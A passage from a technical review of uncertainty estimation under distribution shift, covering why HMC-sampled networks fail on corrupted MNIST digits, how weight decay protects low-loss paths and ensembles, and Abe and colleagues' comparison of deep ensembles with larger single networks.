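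Averaging does not remove this error. The random changes to the unit's input average to zero, but the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average output rises from 0 to 0.083. The same thing happens to other units in the layer, and later layers process the combined errors. In a model that is linear in its weights, the random changes would not affect the average output.

Weight decay prevents this problem in an ordinarily trained network. The training data do not affect the unused weights, so weight decay drives them towards zero, and the border pixels then have almost no effect on the output when they light up.

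The problem can also affect pixels that are not always black. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the pixels differ, this random difference affects the network's output. Convolutional layers have the same weakness when the small patches they process contain such regularities. Izmailov and colleagues argue that noise is especially harmful because it breaks these regularities, while shifting an image sideways leaves its patches almost unchanged.

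The table shows the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST digits under several corruptions.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

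HMC did much worse than ordinary training on noise and brightness, but about equally well on stripes. With a similar network, raising the number of HMC samples from 10 to 1,200 left accuracy on the brightness test at about 23%, so too few samples cannot explain HMC's failures.

A more targeted experiment by Izmailov and colleagues supports the proposed mechanism. When they added noise only along directions in which the training images hardly vary, HMC lost accuracy, while the ordinarily trained network was very robust. The two were similarly robust to noise along the directions of greatest variation.

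Results with very small training sets were further evidence of the problem, because more features are constant by chance in such sets. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

HMC's problem under shift therefore comes partly from the prior. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It substantially improved accuracy on corrupted images, often to about the level of a deep ensemble, though it did not solve every case.

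The prior did not help with a shift that removes a misleading clue. Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels to the training digits that perfectly revealed the class, then tested on digits without them. A deep ensemble reached 73.0% accuracy, a convolutional network sampled with HMC reached 64.3%, and an ordinarily trained network reached 48.6%. Accurate sampling therefore does not always do worse than a single network under shift.

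### Does a path avoid the problem?

In the same study, Izmailov and colleagues explain why several rough approximations avoid the problem. A deep ensemble averages ordinarily trained networks, whose outputs do not depend on the unused pixels. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights from late in training, after weight decay has shrunk those attached to the unused pixels. Dropout also starts from a trained network.

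The study does not test a low-loss path, but the same reasoning applies. Take the weight of a pixel that is always zero, and suppose that its values in the two endpoint networks are a and b. The bend of a quadratic Bézier curve starts halfway between the endpoints, so its value for this weight is (a + b)/2. Curve training receives no gradient for the weight and leaves it there, unless weight decay shrinks it further. Substituting into the formula for the curve gives

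(1 − t)²a + 2t(1 − t)(a + b)/2 + t²b = (1 − t)a + tb

The weight therefore stays between its two endpoint values along the whole path. If weight decay has made both values nearly zero, the pixel has almost no effect on any network on the path. The same is true of good networks in the surrounding plane, as long as they are not many times farther out than the endpoints.

The protection comes from weight decay, not from the path. Izmailov and colleagues note that without explicit regularisation, the unused weights would stay at their random initial values. A path would then run from one endpoint's random values to the other's. Averaging two independent values reduces their typical size by only about 30%, so even the midpoint would remain sensitive to the changed pixel.

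Whether weight decay shrinks unused weights enough depends on the training settings. A rough calculation suggests that the settings Benton and colleagues used for VGG-16 would shrink an unused weight to less than a millionth of its initial value. The control points of a free Bézier curve all start at random values, so each needs similar treatment.

Adapters for language models are less well protected, because LoRA's matrix A starts with random entries. If one input feature of an adapted layer is always zero during fine-tuning, its column of A receives no gradient, and weight decay in the LoRA-Curve experiments could shrink that column by at most 0.1%. B learns nonzero values, so if the feature later becomes active, the random entries in A affect the model's output. Features that are exactly zero throughout fine-tuning are probably rare, so the effect may be small, but it would be worth testing.

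Samplers that start from trained networks and then explore all the weights could also lose the protection. Their unused weights start close to zero, but a chain that samples the posterior correctly will spread them out again until their distribution matches the prior. Sommer and colleagues' methods scored well on familiar data, so testing them on shifted data would be especially informative.

Ignoring an unused feature also has a drawback. If every network on a path ignores the border of an image, their disagreement cannot rise when the border changes. This helps them classify a digit with a bright frame around it, but makes it harder to detect a faulty camera. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good method should not become very uncertain about an image that is slightly unusual but still recognisable. They add that accuracy under shift and detection of out-of-distribution inputs need not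 conflict, since deep ensembles improve on single networks at both, although an ensemble also cannot detect a change in a feature that all its members ignore.

### Disagreement and the confidence of a single network

Even when disagreement rises on shifted data, it may add little to what one network's confidence already shows. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction p by

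U(p) = 1 − Σ_c p_c²

This is zero for a certain prediction. For an ensemble,

U(average prediction) = average U of the members + variance of the members' predictions

where the variance is summed over the classes. For two networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an uncertainty of 0.50. Each member has an uncertainty of 0.18, and the remaining 0.32 is the variance, which measures their disagreement.

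Abe and colleagues measured disagreement between ensemble members on familiar and shifted images, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The shifted data included corrupted images and new photographs of the same classes from other sources. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images overall, but almost identical on familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty. Any remaining differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. These results suggest that, in these ensembles, disagreement adds little warning of shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

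A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the variance is 0.01 on easy images and 0.10 on hard ones, in both the familiar and the shifted data. If 10% of the familiar images are hard, their average variance is 0.019. If 40% of the shifted images are hard, their average is 0.046. Disagreement more than doubles only because the shifted data contain more images on which each network is already unsure.

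This makes it risky to interpret disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty and each member's own uncertainty as aleatoric. If that interpretation were right, members should disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones at every level of member uncertainty. Abe and colleagues report that exact Bayesian inference behaves this way, and conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples.

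They then asked whether a larger single network could replace an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single Wide ResNet-18-4 had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected in the same way. The two approaches also helped on mostly the same images. Their per-image improvements over one ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles.

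Abe and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. A single network's error on shifted data closely tracks its error on familiar data. If, for example, single networks with 5% error on familiar images typically have 22% error on shifted ones, an ensemble with 5% error on familiar images has extra robustness only if its error on the shifted images is clearly below 22%. The study found no such advantage for ensembles in accuracy, NLL or Brier score, even when they combined different network designs.

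A single network's expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar data only weakly predicted its ECE on shifted data, so Abe and colleagues measured calibration with a version based on squared errors, which was more predictable. They again found no advantage for ensembles. Because the relationship for ECE is weak, a path with good ECE on ordinary test images may be poorly calibrated on corrupted ones.

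Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a given network, and note that training a single network that performs as well is not always straightforward. Their shifted data contained only classes from the training set, so the results leave open whether disagreement between ensemble members helps to detect inputs that belong to none of those classes, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The SVHN comparison by Fort and colleagues does not settle this either, because it does not account for how uncertain each network was on its own.

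The same check is missing from the experiments on paths. For example, LoRA-Curve's higher mutual information would be stronger evidence of epistemic uncertainty if it rose on unfamiliar questions that the individual networks answered at least as confidently as familiar ones.
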